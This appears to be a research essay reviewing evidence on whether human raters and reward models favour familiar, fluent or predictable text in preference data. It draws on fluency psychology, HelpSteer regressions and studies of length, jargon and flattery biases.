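Graf and Landwehr proposed the pleasure-interest model to explain why people like some things that are hard to process. Husselman, Filho and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*. People first react automatically, with pleasure or displeasure, mainly according to how easy the thing is to perceive. If it is difficult and they want something to think about, they examine it further. They find it interesting if they can make sense of it, and may end up bored or confused if they can't.

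Husselman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with abstract paintings that varied in complexity and in how easily people could find meaning in them. People rated complex paintings as more beautiful than simple ones at the three highest levels of meaningfulness, but not at the two lowest. They seem to have enjoyed complexity only when they could make sense of it, so ease of understanding still mattered. Readers of the jar answer have to make a small effort of this kind to work out that the jar stands for the calendar's leftover quarter-days.

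Husselman and colleagues' own experiments used graffiti that other people had rated as low, moderate or high in interest. Participants liked the graffiti more when it had been rated as more interesting. This is weaker support for the model, since people may call an image interesting partly because they like it.

*When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (Belke, Leder and Carbon, 2015) compared portraits that were easy to take in with more challenging ones. People came to like the challenging portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely saw them again. Raters also evaluate what they see, so they might come to like a demanding answer more if they judged it repeatedly. They usually judge an answer only once, however, which may not be enough.

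Most of this research concerns pictures and sounds, but Bohrn, Altmann and colleagues (2012) tested written German in *Old Proverbs in New Skins*, using sets of 40 proverbs and sentences. They changed one word in each of a set of familiar proverbs, such as "Time is money". Some changes kept the meaning ("Time means money") and others altered it ("Time eats money"). They also included unfamiliar proverbs and plain sentences. The phrases in each set were similar in length and used similarly common words, so the main difference between a proverb and its altered versions was whether people already knew the phrase.

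Three theories made different predictions about which proverbs people would find most beautiful. One is that people like what is easy to read, so they should prefer the familiar proverbs. Another is that they enjoy language that slows them down, which would favour the unfamiliar ones. The third is that they like a recognisable phrase with a new meaning, such as "weapons of mass distraction", so they should prefer versions like "Time eats money".

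The 26 participants rated the familiar proverbs the most beautiful. The versions with new meanings produced more activity in brain regions linked to emotion, so readers may have responded to the new meaning without finding it more beautiful. Changing a word may also have spoiled the rhythm of some proverbs, and the familiar ones may have survived because they were well phrased. Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence here, because it concerns familiar wording rather than just familiar objects. It supports a preference for stock phrases in judgements of beauty, but the participants were not judging whether a text answered someone's question.

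### When familiarity should raise or lower a rating

Mrkva and Van Boven's participants were paid online workers, as many raters are, but they were not comparing model answers. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from what raters do, not a finding about raters.

| Factor | Condition | Expected effect of familiarity | Evidence | Does this hold in paid labelling work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
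| Number of exposures | New wording that people have met a few times | Raises the rating | Zajonc | Sometimes, for example with a new model's favourite phrases |
| Number of exposures | One more encounter with a word people already know well | No change | Zajonc | Yes, for most words in most answers |
| Boredom | Many repetitions with close attention | Raises the rating, then lowers it again | Szpunar and colleagues | Plausibly, on long projects with similar answers |
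| Task | Repetition in the background of another task | Raises the rating | Szpunar and colleagues | Rarely, since raters are supposed to read closely |
| Task | The item is typical of one category but the task calls for another | Lowers the rating | Androgynous faces | Yes, for example when a prompt asks for an original joke and the answer is a stock explanation |
| Expertise | Long practice with the category | Makes distorted examples seem worse, but average ones no better | Diel and Lewis | Only for raters who know the subject or genre well |
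| Complexity | The less familiar item is difficult but makes sense after some thought | Lowers the familiar item's advantage, and may reverse it | Husselman and colleagues | Only if raters have the time and interest to think about it |
| Complexity | The less familiar item remains hard to understand | Favours the familiar item | Husselman and colleagues | Probably, especially when raters are in a hurry |
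| Content | People already see the item as negative | No change | Mrkva and Van Boven | Probably, when an answer is plainly wrong or offensive |

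## How ease and familiarity can tip a rater's choice

To label a comparison, a rater reads two answers, forms an impression of each, perhaps checks some facts, and picks one. An answer that is easy to read can gain an advantage at any of these steps. Researchers see the label but not the thinking behind it, so any account of the rater's judgement is partly inferred from laboratory psychology. Some support also comes from experiments in which people judged machine-written texts.

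### Reading and first impressions

Raters do not always read every word. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) paid people to compare pairs of scientific abstracts, much as a rater compares answers. Two items contained an instruction, partway through the text, to click the left-hand button. Juzek and Ward excluded the 158 of 400 recruits who did not follow it both times.

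A rater who skims the two leap-year answers will probably understand the stock one, because its phrases are familiar enough to fill in from a few words. The jar answer depends on the clause about a quarter of a day. A rater who misses that clause won't see what the jar has to do with the calendar, and may reasonably think the answer makes no sense. Familiarity then affects which answer the rater understands as well as which one they like.

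A rater who reads both in full may still find the stock answer slightly more pleasant and convincing, and the screen layout may add to this. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers, which appear side by side. They say this layout makes differences in language and style more noticeable than separate conversations would. They did not test the claim, but it fits the evidence that people judge ease by comparison. Differences in accuracy are harder to see because it takes some knowledge to tell which answer is right.

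### Checking, or not checking

Suppose one of the answers were instead "The Earth's spin is gradually slowing, so we add an extra day every four years to keep the calendar in line with the seasons." This reads as smoothly as the stock answer, but it is wrong, because the slowing spin is a reason for leap seconds, not leap days. A rater who knows this will reject the answer. Others would have to look it up, and nothing in the wording prompts them to. If they take easy reading as a sign of truth, they may not realise they are guessing.

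Readers who don't know the original language can't check a machine translation for accuracy, so they can judge only how it reads. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five translated news passages and asked after each one how much they trusted the translation system. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and smooth but wrong for the rest. The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The smooth but wrong one lowered it by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

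Everyone then read a human translation of the same passage, which should have exposed the error. Yet people who had seen the wrong translation trusted it no less afterwards (3.11, compared with 3.00 before). They may not have noticed the discrepancy, but we can't tell because Martindale and Carpuat did not test whether they understood the human version.

This pilot had one passage of each kind and about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate loss of trust in the wrong translation. It also does not isolate fluency, because the clumsy passage was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers got a simple question about it wrong. They may have lost trust because they couldn't work out what it meant, which would be reasonable.

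In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated clumsy wording from errors of meaning more clearly. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a Spanish-speaking character find something she had lost. Visitors read four of her messages in Spanish and in English translation, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Two of the translations contained errors. Some visitors saw clumsy phrases that did not affect the choice of picture, while others saw errors of meaning, such as "Write letters" for a message about stepping on letters.

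Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed both clumsy phrases and wrong meanings. Those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy phrases, and they chose the wrong picture more often when a wrong meaning pointed to it. The errors had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their choices. Similarly, a rater who judges a medical or legal answer without training in the subject can probably tell that it reads well but not whether it is right.

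Visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy phrases, although English speakers had spotted them in earlier checks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people who cannot check judge by fluency instead. But only 63 visitors had no Spanish, about 21 for each type of error, so the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. Those who had seen clumsy but harmless phrases averaged 2.81, not significantly different from the 2.90 average among those whose translations had pointed to the wrong picture. Clumsy wording therefore lowered willingness about as much as misleading translations did, even though the researchers had told visitors after each choice whether it was right. Both groups were slightly less willing than those who had seen harmless errors of meaning,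 who averaged 3.00.

Of the experiments with machine-written text, this one comes closest to isolating fluency, because the clumsy translations kept the information people needed. Clumsy English is still a fault in a translation, so marking it down is not in itself a bias. It is more worrying that people who knew some Spanish noticed this fault but missed the more serious one.

### Why close comparisons are easiest to tip

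*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of ways to collect feedback on generated text, notes that numerical scores may fail to distinguish outputs of similar quality. Choosing between two answers always distinguishes them, but a rater with no other reason to prefer one may pick the one that was easier to read, perhaps without realizing it. Students in McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's experiment rated rhyming sayings as more accurate, then all 60 denied that such sayings are more accurate.

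Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small advantage changes raters' choices more when the two answers are otherwise closely matched. If they are equal, an extra 0.4 for familiarity raises the stock answer's share of choices from 50% to 60%. If the jar answer is better by 3 points, the same 0.4 raises the stock answer's share only from about 5% to 7%.

That calculation keeps the advantage at 0.4, but the advantage may well grow when answers are hard to check or raters are short of time. Buyers in the eBay experiment gave more weight to a seller's reputation than to an easy name, and they could see the reputation at a glance. A rater who would need 20 minutes to verify an answer has nothing similar to look at, and one in a hurry may not read far enough to find the difference between two answers. The translation results support the point about checking, though people who know Spanish may differ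 from other visitors in other ways. The point about time is an inference, because neither experiment varied how long people had.

### How firm the choices are

A small advantage for familiar text would change few labels if most preferences were strong. One way to test how strong they are is to ask people to make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to personal information about them, and the other came from the same model without that access. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

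| What they said the first time | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One answer was much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One answer was slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These real repeated choices are the most direct evidence on the question, but there are few of them. The 95% confidence interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six, even before accounting for all the choices coming from ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who changed their minds may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer.

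Other features of the test should have made the choices firmer than usual. The participants judged answers to their own questions, so they knew what they wanted. The researchers had also used a model to select pairs that differed substantially. Raters who compare similar answers to a stranger's prompt may well be less consistent.

Raters' preferences can be strong enough to carry information but still easy to shift. If raters picked their favoured answer 80% of the time in every comparison, and chose independently each time, they would repeat their choice on a second viewing 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Adding 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the familiar answer would raise the 80% figure to 86% if the favoured answer were the familiar one, or lower it to 73% if the other answer were.

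The repeat test indicates how easily a rater's choice could be tipped, but not what tips it, so inconsistency alone isn't evidence of a fluency effect. A rater who tossed a coin would add noise to the labels but no bias, and a rater who always picked the smoother answer would be perfectly consistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels record no settled preference. They draw on research into political surveys, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion and give a different answer months later. They distinguish having no opinion from constructing a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. A rater with no preference may choose at random, but one who is constructing a preference could be influenced by how easily an answer reads.

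Their paper is mainly an argument, but they support it by reanalysing two existing sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of model replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests were, ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

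Wording can therefore change a judgement even when the meaning stays much the same, though Ghafouri and colleagues did not examine whether people rated the easier wording higher. Scores may also make people look less consistent than choices would, because someone who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day would still prefer the same answer in any pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. They argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which remained among people who had passed attention checks.

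Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether labels shift with the rater's state, especially under lasting stress. They present a formal argument and a plan for testing it, but no new data from raters. In their model, each answer's score depends on the rater's state, so the labels reflect an average over the states raters were in. Collecting more labels averages the effect away if those states push judgements in different directions, but not if many raters spend long periods in a state that pushes judgements the same way. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and much less from people who compare answers.

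Tired raters may rely more than rested ones on how easy an answer is to process, but this is an open question. As a made-up example, if rested raters chose the more familiar of two equally good answers 52% of the time, tired raters chose it 60% of the time, and each group supplied half the labels, the familiar answer would win 56% of the time overall.

### Overused words and imitation poems

An experiment that isolated fluency would give people two equally good texts with the same content, one easier to read. Juzek and Ward held the content roughly constant but varied the wording, to find out whether human preferences could explain why language models overuse certain words. They had a base model from Meta's Llama family and the assistant Meta made from it continue medical abstracts from 2020, then listed the words the assistant used more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4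 uses per million words.

Juzek and Ward then had the assistant write hundreds of abstracts from each of several sets of notes. They chose 30 pairs of abstracts, each abstract about 105 words long, in which one version had many of the listed words and the other had few. They recruited people from poorer countries, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in such countries. Across 4,039 choices, people preferred the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1.

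Even this small preference may not be real. The researchers' main test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treated every choice as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether the share differed from zero when they should have compared it with 50%. By that model's figures, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and researchers usually require about two.

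The preference also reversed in pairs where the version with more listed words included "nuanced". People chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data and suggest that the word may have stood out. If so, readers may have discounted its influence once they noticed it, as Oppenheimer's readers did with the low toner.

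Even a firm result would not show that people prefer easy text, because words such as "underscore" and "generalizability" are no easier than the alternatives. The method also selected words that the base model seldom used, so the preferred abstracts may have been less typical by the log-likelihood measure. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar material may treat certain words as signs of quality, or that the preference may reflect the raters' age or dialect. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

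Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, found a much larger preference. They had 696 people in the United States rate ten short poems on seven-point scales. Five were by well-known poets, and five were imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The imitations scored 1.05 points higher for overall quality, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and every imitation scored higher than every human poem. Participants told that all the poems came from AI gave lower ratings than those told that all were human, so a preference for AI as an author does not explain the result.

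Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI imitations partly because they were easier to understand. In a separate experiment, 1,634 people tried to guess which poems came from AI. When explaining their guesses, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, or something similar, compared with 29 times for the imitations.

However, the poems differed in much more than ease. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) examined the full collection of 100 from which the ten came. Nearly all the imitations had a regular metre and a simple rhyme scheme, and their vocabulary was much easier. The human poems were unusually difficult, and some of the Chaucer was in Middle English. Davis suspects that more accessible poets, such as Longfellow or Frost, would have done better. He still accepts that ease explains the gap, which is plausible, but rhyme, rhythm and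 a cheerful mood could each account for part of it.

The preference may also be reasonable. Someone who wants a pleasant verse for a birthday card is better off with a poem that is clear on first reading. The originality ratings are harder to defend, because readers rated the imitations about as original as the human poems, while Davis found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase among the 50 imitations in the collection.

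## Do preference datasets favour predictable text?

The experiments with abstracts and poems tested a few dozen texts. Preference datasets contain thousands of answers that raters have already judged, so researchers can check whether the more predictable answer tends to win. Zhang and colleagues released the main test of this kind in October 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They found that predictable answers win more often, by a modest margin. It is much harder to tell whether they win because they are familiar or because they are better.

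### The HelpSteer regressions

The main data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had one language model write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 people in the United States then scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because the dataset contains no direct comparisons, Zhang and colleagues later paired answers to the same prompt and counted the one with the higher helpfulness score as the winner.

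To hold merit fixed, they selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score. They measured typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in typicality as its only input:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(α × (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))),

where ℓ is an answer's average log-likelihood per token. True utility drops out of the formula because the method assumes that equally correct answers are equally good. Zhang and colleagues also fitted all 28,283 pairs, this time adding the difference in correctness scores as a second input.

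| Pairs | Base model | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Chance of winning at +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 58.7% |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 59.5% |
| All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 64.3% |
| All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 64.7% |

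Chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.43 to 0.71, and p is below 10⁻¹⁴. The two base models give similar results, so the finding does not depend on one model's quirks.

### What the odds mean for a single choice

The odds ratios are for a gap in log-likelihood of one standard deviation of those gaps. For the matched pairs and Llama, this works out to about 0.62 nats per token (log 1.42 divided by 0.57). At that gap, a typical token in the more predictable answer is about 1.85 times as probable as one in the other answer.

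At odds of 1.42 to 1, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival has a 58.7% chance of winning (1.42/2.42), and the rival has a 41.3% chance. Zhang and colleagues report this 17-point difference as an increase in the chance of winning, but it covers two standard deviations, from −1 to +1. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical gains 8.7 points over an even choice.

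Most gaps are smaller than one standard deviation. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the more typical answer wins about 57% of the matched pairs overall. By contrast, The Decoder's news article *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* reported that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer. For the more typical answer to win 95% of the time, the gap would have to be about 5.2 nats per token, or more than eight standard deviations.

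The 57% applies only to pairs with a winner. HelpSteer's answers would form roughly 50,000 pairs, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have left out nearly half of them because the helpfulness scores were equal. A slight preference for familiar text could matter most in these tied pairs, but nobody knows which answers raters would have chosen if forced to. HelpSteer may also understate the effect because its raters scored each answer on its own, which probably makes it matter less that one answer is easier to read than another.

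### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also tested four other datasets with five smaller base models. Most of these have no separate scores for correctness and helpfulness, so the researchers could not match the pairs on merit. They took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often each base model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Share of pairs in which the preferred answer was likelier (range over five base models) |
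|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

The lowest rate that Zhang and colleagues report is 1.6 points above chance, although they describe the rates as 4 to 12 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, random variation can easily move a result by two points in either direction, so the lowest rate is not clearly above 50%.

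Only the top two rows are evidence about people alone, and they include the weakest results. UltraFeedback records GPT-4's preferences, and model judges may favour predictable text more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with people using Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Four of the six model judges they examined favoured predictable answers more strongly than the visitors did, and so did newer Llama models. They could not include GPT-4 because they could not obtain its probabilities.

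An earlier count on human preferences found much less. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes models assign higher probability to the answers people prefer. They also measured seven base models, which had not yet had this training, using 1,000 examples at a time. The table gives the range across these seven models for three datasets of human choices.

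| Dataset | Preferred answer likelier per token | Preferred answer likelier in total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test portion | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, training portion | 52.7–54.4% | 46.3–46.8% |
| AlpacaFarm | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test portion | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training portion | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |

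In HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, where raters compared model answers, the per-token rates are close to an even split. Chance can move a rate by about three points in samples of this size, so most of these rates are compatible with no preference. The Stanford dataset instead uses Reddit comments written by people, and counts a comment as preferred if it got more votes than an earlier one. The rates in its two portions fall on opposite sides of an even split. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the result depends on which posts are in the sample.

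On another dataset of synthetic questions and pairs of model answers, the same base models gave the preferred answer a higher per-token likelihood in 82% to 94% of pairs. A general human preference for typical text would not by itself produce rates of 50% in one dataset and 90% in another, so the rates must also depend on how the researchers constructed the pairs, especially how much the two answers differ in quality.

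### Averages, totals and length

The result reversed when Chen and colleagues used an answer's total log-likelihood (right-hand column of the last table). By this measure, the preferred answer was usually the less likely one in all three datasets. This is mostly because totals penalise longer answers, which people often prefer. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −1.5, and another has 30 tokens averaging −1.2. The longer answer is more predictable per token, but its total is lower, at −36 compared with −30.

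Zhang and colleagues write their equation with an answer's total probability but estimate α with the per-token average, which is the better measure of familiarity. A positive α in their regressions is therefore not evidence that raters favour answers with a higher total probability, the quantity used in their theory of mode collapse.

Averaging does not fully remove the influence of length. Later words in an answer are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so longer answers tend to be more predictable on average. In HelpSteer, helpfulness scores were also slightly higher for longer answers (a correlation of 0.20) and for answers that raters scored as more verbose (0.26). Answer lengths in HelpSteer vary widely, with a mean of 497 characters and a standard deviation of 427, and the regressions did not control for length, so some of α could come from this effect.

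HelpSteer2 gives some reason to think length is not the whole explanation. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that the correlation between length and helpfulness fell to 0.08 in the newer dataset, and the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to 0.06. Yet the preferred answer was still the more probable one in 56% to 61% of pairs. Correctness could explain this, because its correlation with helpfulness is 0.94 in HelpSteer2 and Zhang and colleagues did not match those pairs on correctness.

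### Is predictable text better text?

Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer, used nearly the same measure as Zhang and colleagues to assess how coherent their own models' answers were. They calculated the answers' perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is a rescaled version of the average log-likelihood per token, and it is lower when a text is more predictable. They chose a base model that could distinguish real documents from copies with the sentences in the wrong order at least 98.5% of the time. The measure that Zhang and colleagues interpret as typicality can therefore equally indicate coherence, which raters are right to prefer.

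One reason to expect this in HelpSteer is that the less typical of two answers may often be the one with a mistake in it. The same model wrote all four answers to a prompt, and they differ only because it chose its words partly at random. People generally write unusual sentences on purpose, but an improbable word from a model may be a mistake, and the rest of the answer may build on it. This is an inference, since nobody has checked how often it happened in HelpSteer, but it fits Nik Khah and Bahreini's observation that text built from improbable words is often broken.

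Another problem is that many of HelpSteer's prompts include a document to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about (the average prompt is about 2,500 characters long). In these tasks, high likelihood partly measures faithfulness to the source, because log-likelihood depends on the prompt and an answer that keeps to the document's wording scores as highly predictable. For example, if a prompt includes a contract and asks when it expires, "31 March 2027" is very predictable given the contract, although no rater would call it a familiar phrase.

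The regressions also suggest that likelihood is connected with quality. In the fit to all pairs, α is smaller than in the matched pairs, but the odds ratio is larger. This is possible because the standard deviation of the likelihood gap is about 1.3 nats per token across all pairs, compared with 0.6 in the matched ones. From these figures, I estimate that the gaps are more than twice as wide when the two correctness scores differ. Whatever makes one answer more correct than another seems to make their likelihoods differ too.

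*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) found a similar pattern in *UltraFeedback*, where preferences were clearer when the preferred and rejected answers differed more in per-token likelihood. The measure ignored which answer was likelier, so this does not mean that the likelier answer was the better one. It does suggest that answers with very different likelihoods usually differ in more than how familiar they sound.

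Larger base models also agree with preference labels more often. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, tested four sizes of the base model Qwen2.5 on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models. The smallest gave the preferred answer the higher per-token likelihood in 61.5% of pairs and the largest in 72.6%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend and interpret it as a stronger typicality bias. But the labels are the same for every model, so a larger model's likelihoods must better reflect either what people find familiar or what makes an answer good. Li found high agreement on code, where a good answer is often one that works, and lower agreement on safety questions and on pairs designed to mislead. This pattern fits the second explanation somewhat better, and Li warns against interpreting likelihood as preference.

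The effect of likelihood also can't be linear at every level of likelihood, although the equation assumes it is. A text that repeats one phrase is extremely predictable, and nobody wants to read it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tested simple programs that produce artificially predictable text, and three of four model judges ranked every one of them below all the trained language models in the comparison. Human judges would presumably agree. At best, α describes the effect of likelihood within the range of ordinary answers.

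### What better controls might show

HelpSteer includes scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, which anyone could add to the regression along with length. No published reanalysis seems to have done so, and no work from 2026 appears to have repeated the original regressions. Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat the result as settled. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites it as evidence that raters favour likelier answers even at equal correctness, without retesting it.

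The published statistics give a rough idea of what the extra scores would change. Correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.8525, so it accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of the correlation). All four scores together account for 73.0%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add only about 0.3 percentage points, so they are unlikely to explain much of α. Completeness is probably not the missing factor either, at least not entirely, because HelpSteer's guidelines defined a correct answer as one that also covers everything the prompt asks for.

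This calculation pools answers to different prompts, and the coherence score is crude. Most answers scored near the top of the scale. When Wang and colleagues began collecting HelpSteer2 with similar guidelines, agreement between raters was only 0.17 for coherence, compared with 0.47 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may well notice that one answer is clearer and give it a higher helpfulness score but not a higher coherence score. Length could also matter more than the verbosity score suggests.

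The problems so far would make α too high, but the correctness score may make it too low. The same person scored each answer's correctness and helpfulness, and an easy, confident answer can seem more correct than it is. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* varied how assertive model answers were and found that assertiveness strongly biased people's judgements of factual accuracy.

Suppose the stock leap-year answer and the jar answer are equally correct, but a rater scores the stock answer 4 for correctness and the jar answer 3, only because the stock answer sounds more authoritative. The matched sample would exclude this pair, and the rater's bias with it. The regression on all pairs would include it but attribute the stock answer's advantage to correctness. Matching on a score that fluency has already influenced removes part of the effect Zhang and colleagues were trying to measure.

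Existing datasets cannot show which of these errors is larger. The regressions are good evidence that raters in HelpSteer gave more predictable answers higher helpfulness scores than the answers' correctness scores would explain. They are weaker evidence that familiarity was the reason, and 0.57 is not a reliable estimate of the bias, which could be larger or smaller.

### An experiment that could settle it

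A decisive experiment would use pairs of answers that differ in familiarity and as little else as possible. Editors could write both versions with the same facts in the same order, and the same length and layout. One version might end with the familiar "to keep the calendar in line with the seasons" and the other with the less familiar "so that the calendar and the seasons do not part company". The jar answer would be a poor choice because it adds an image and a joke.

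To check that both versions are equally good, researchers could have specialists verify the facts and have a separate group of readers each read one version and then answer questions about leap years. They would keep only pairs in which readers learned equally well from either version in the same amount of time. They would also need to confirm that the versions differ in familiarity, both by comparing log-likelihoods and by asking readers which wording they had seen more often.

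New raters would then choose between the versions. A partial model is an image study that tested whether typicality can outweigh an error. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) paired typical but incorrect images with correct but less typical ones, and asked six people which better matched a description. The images appeared in random left–right order, and people could call a tie. In the text study, the equal pairs would show whether raters favour familiar wording at all. Adding pairs in which the more familiar version contains an error would show how much quality they give up for it.

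Researchers could also keep the texts the same and change what raters have read beforehand, as Zajonc did with his made-up words. Half the raters would first read several unrelated answers containing "do not part company", and the other half would read the same answers without it. Both groups would then judge the same texts, so if the first group chose the version with that phrase more often, the quality of the texts could not explain the difference. A null result would be weaker evidence against a familiarity effect, because a few exposures in an afternoon are a poor substitute for years of reading stock phrases.

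If familiar versions really win 57% of equal pairs, a study with about 400 independent comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a rate of 52%, it would need about 4,900. Both numbers would rise if each person judged many pairs. If the result were near 57%, most of the HelpSteer estimate could be bias. A result near 50% would suggest that raters mostly rewarded answers that were better in ways the correctness score did not record.

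## Length, formatting, jargon and flattery: which style preferences are fluency effects?

Besides typicality bias, researchers have looked for biases toward length, lists and headings, jargon, vagueness and flattery in preference labels and reward models. Ease of processing could explain some of these style preferences, but it seems to predict the opposite of others. Raters may prefer a list to a dense paragraph because it is easier to follow. But an answer that begins "The non-integer length of the tropical year necessitates periodic intercalation" is harder to follow than the stock leap-year answer, so a rater who prefers it must have some other reason.

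### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of model answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to increase the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, because rewriting has side effects and both rewrites would have them.

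Three people judged each pair, and the version most of them chose counted as the human preference. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions were mostly about research on language technology. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset, scored the same pairs.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, the version with more jargon in 20.9%, the flattering version in about half, and the structured version in roughly 90%. Padding and jargon make text harder to read and lists make it easier, so the choices on length, jargon and structure fit a preference for easy text, but they fit a preference for good writing equally well.

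The reward models matched human preferences much more closely on structure than on the other four features. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, the one with more jargon in 47.5% and the vaguer one in about 61%. Across all five features, their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% expected by chance. This mismatch rate was about 13% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. Some of the mismatch arises because the human judges were themselves divided. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, and on 19 of the 85 such flattery pairs.

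To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their training data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but Skywork mixes labels from people and models, so the imbalances are not purely human.

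To correct this, they trained the reward models further on pairs in which only the worse answer had the feature. They made these from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and keeping the original label. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, hardly changed.

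| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the version with more of it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
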